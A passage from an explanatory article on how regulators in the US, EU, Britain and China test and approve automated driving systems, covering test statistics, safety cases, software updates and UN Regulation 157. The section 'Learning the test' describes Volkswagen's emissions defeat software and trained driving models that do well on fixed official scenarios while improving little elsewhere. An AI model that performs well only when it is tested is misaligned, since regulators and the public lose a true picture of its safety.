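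A driving test also needs many more repetitions than a brake test to support a claim about reliability. Suppose a rule requires a car to handle 20 staged encounters with a school bus without a mistake. At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent in encounters like those on the track. The test would still catch a car that consistently failed to respond to a stop arm. To support a limit of 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 encounters without a mistake, and about 300 more for each additional competency.

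### Rules that examine the manufacturer

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation, for countries that use the UN's system of vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), for a wider group that includes the United States and China. NHTSA reports that the United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour.

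According to NHTSA's summary, the draft GTR contained general requirements for the driving task and for how the system interacts with its users. It also required the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. The manufacturer would have to submit a safety case, show that its testing methods and facilities were adequate, and monitor its vehicles after release. Most of these requirements concern the manufacturer's evidence about the car, which an assessor has to read and judge.

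NHTSA describes the result as the first unified global framework for driverless vehicles, but manufacturers' obligations still depend on national law. Under the UN's rules, countries have six months to object to a new regulation, so this one cannot take effect before late December 2026. A country that votes for a global technical regulation (GTR) agrees to put it through its own rule-making process, which may produce a different rule or none.

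Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer must present its safety concept and test results, and the authority audits its safety management system and carries out or witnesses tests. In their original form, the rules allowed at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. They give one death in 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate on the road, which would take 1,500 cars five years at 4,000 hours each a year. An authority that has to decide before the cars go on sale must therefore rely on simulations, track tests and the argument that connects them.

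Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, but the assessor will have to estimate how often careful drivers crash as well as how safely the car drives. A company has to take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The full authorisation scheme can't start until detailed regulations are in place, and the government has planned to start it in the second half of 2027.

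China combines technical standards with approval by the industry ministry. It published a voluntary national standard for automated driving systems in 2024 and then prepared mandatory requirements. In December 2025 the ministry gave conditional approval to two car models that can drive themselves on certain roads but need a driver who can take over.

The treatment of software updates may matter more than the first approval, because the software that an authority approves is not the software that will be running a year later:

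| | What the company must show | Who checks | What happens with an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Compliance with vehicle standards, which do not yet test an ADS's driving | The company certifies; NHTSA can investigate afterwards | The company releases it without prior approval and must recall defective software |
| European Union | A safe design, test results and a sound safety management system | A national approval authority, before sale | The company follows an audited update process and needs further approval if the update affects what the authority approved |
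| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Safety that meets the government's principles | The government, before authorisation and in use | The company must keep the vehicle up to standard, or the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| China | Compliance with standards and the conditions of the ministry's approval | The industry ministry | The company needs approval before it adds or changes automated driving functions |

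In Europe, UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to have a certified process for managing updates. Before each release, the manufacturer has to work out whether the change affects any approved characteristic. This analysis is like the one for a change to a brake valve, but trained models make it harder. The release that sent Waymo's cars past school buses altered predictions used by a feature that had not changed. If a European manufacturer overlooked such a connection, it might conclude that its authority did not need to see the update. China's rule depends less on the manufacturer's judgement, but reviewing every change to a driving function would take a lot of work if releases came every few weeks.

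### Learning the test

Manufacturers value a fixed test because they can run it themselves and know before launch whether a car will pass. A fixed test also lets the public compare cars and lets a court decide whether the regulator applied the rule correctly. But a company that knows the test can prepare for it. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test.

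A trained model can do something similar even when nobody intends to cheat. If developers repeatedly train it on the official scenarios, with the same dummy and the same junction, it may handle these well and improve little elsewhere. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the scenarios and keeping some of them secret, but a manufacturer must know enough about a federal standard to make sure its car complies. A regulator could publish the range of conditions and choose particular ones on the day of the test. Standard 135 already works this way, since the car has to pass at every air temperature between 0 and 40 °C. But a manufacturer could hardly promise that a pedestrian detector would pass for every combination of clothes, posture and background when its developers expect it to make occasional errors.

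An audit can cover what a track test leaves out, such as the training data, the hazards the company considered and how it approves updates. But two competent assessors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and even with UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800 they have no numerical limit to apply. The company also writes most of the documents they read, and Leveson's warning about confirmation bias applies to regulators as much as to the company's engineers.

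Regulators can combine the two methods, as UN Regulation 157 has done since 2021 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver stands by. It requires an audit, but it also states when the car must avoid another vehicle that cuts in. If the other car is slower, keeps a steady speed and has been visibly moving across for long enough, the system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is more than

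v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula gives the system 0.35 seconds to react and assumes that it then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car is closing at 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A tester can measure all of these quantities, and unlike the proposed brake test, this one includes the time the software takes to respond. The audit then has to deal with the situations for which nobody has written a formula.

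NHTSA may find this combination harder to adopt, even though it voted for a GTR whose draft required a safety case. An American standard could objectively require a company to submit a safety case with certain sections and an independent assessor's signature, since an inspector could check for these and get the same answer every time. Whether the argument is convincing would still be a matter of judgement.
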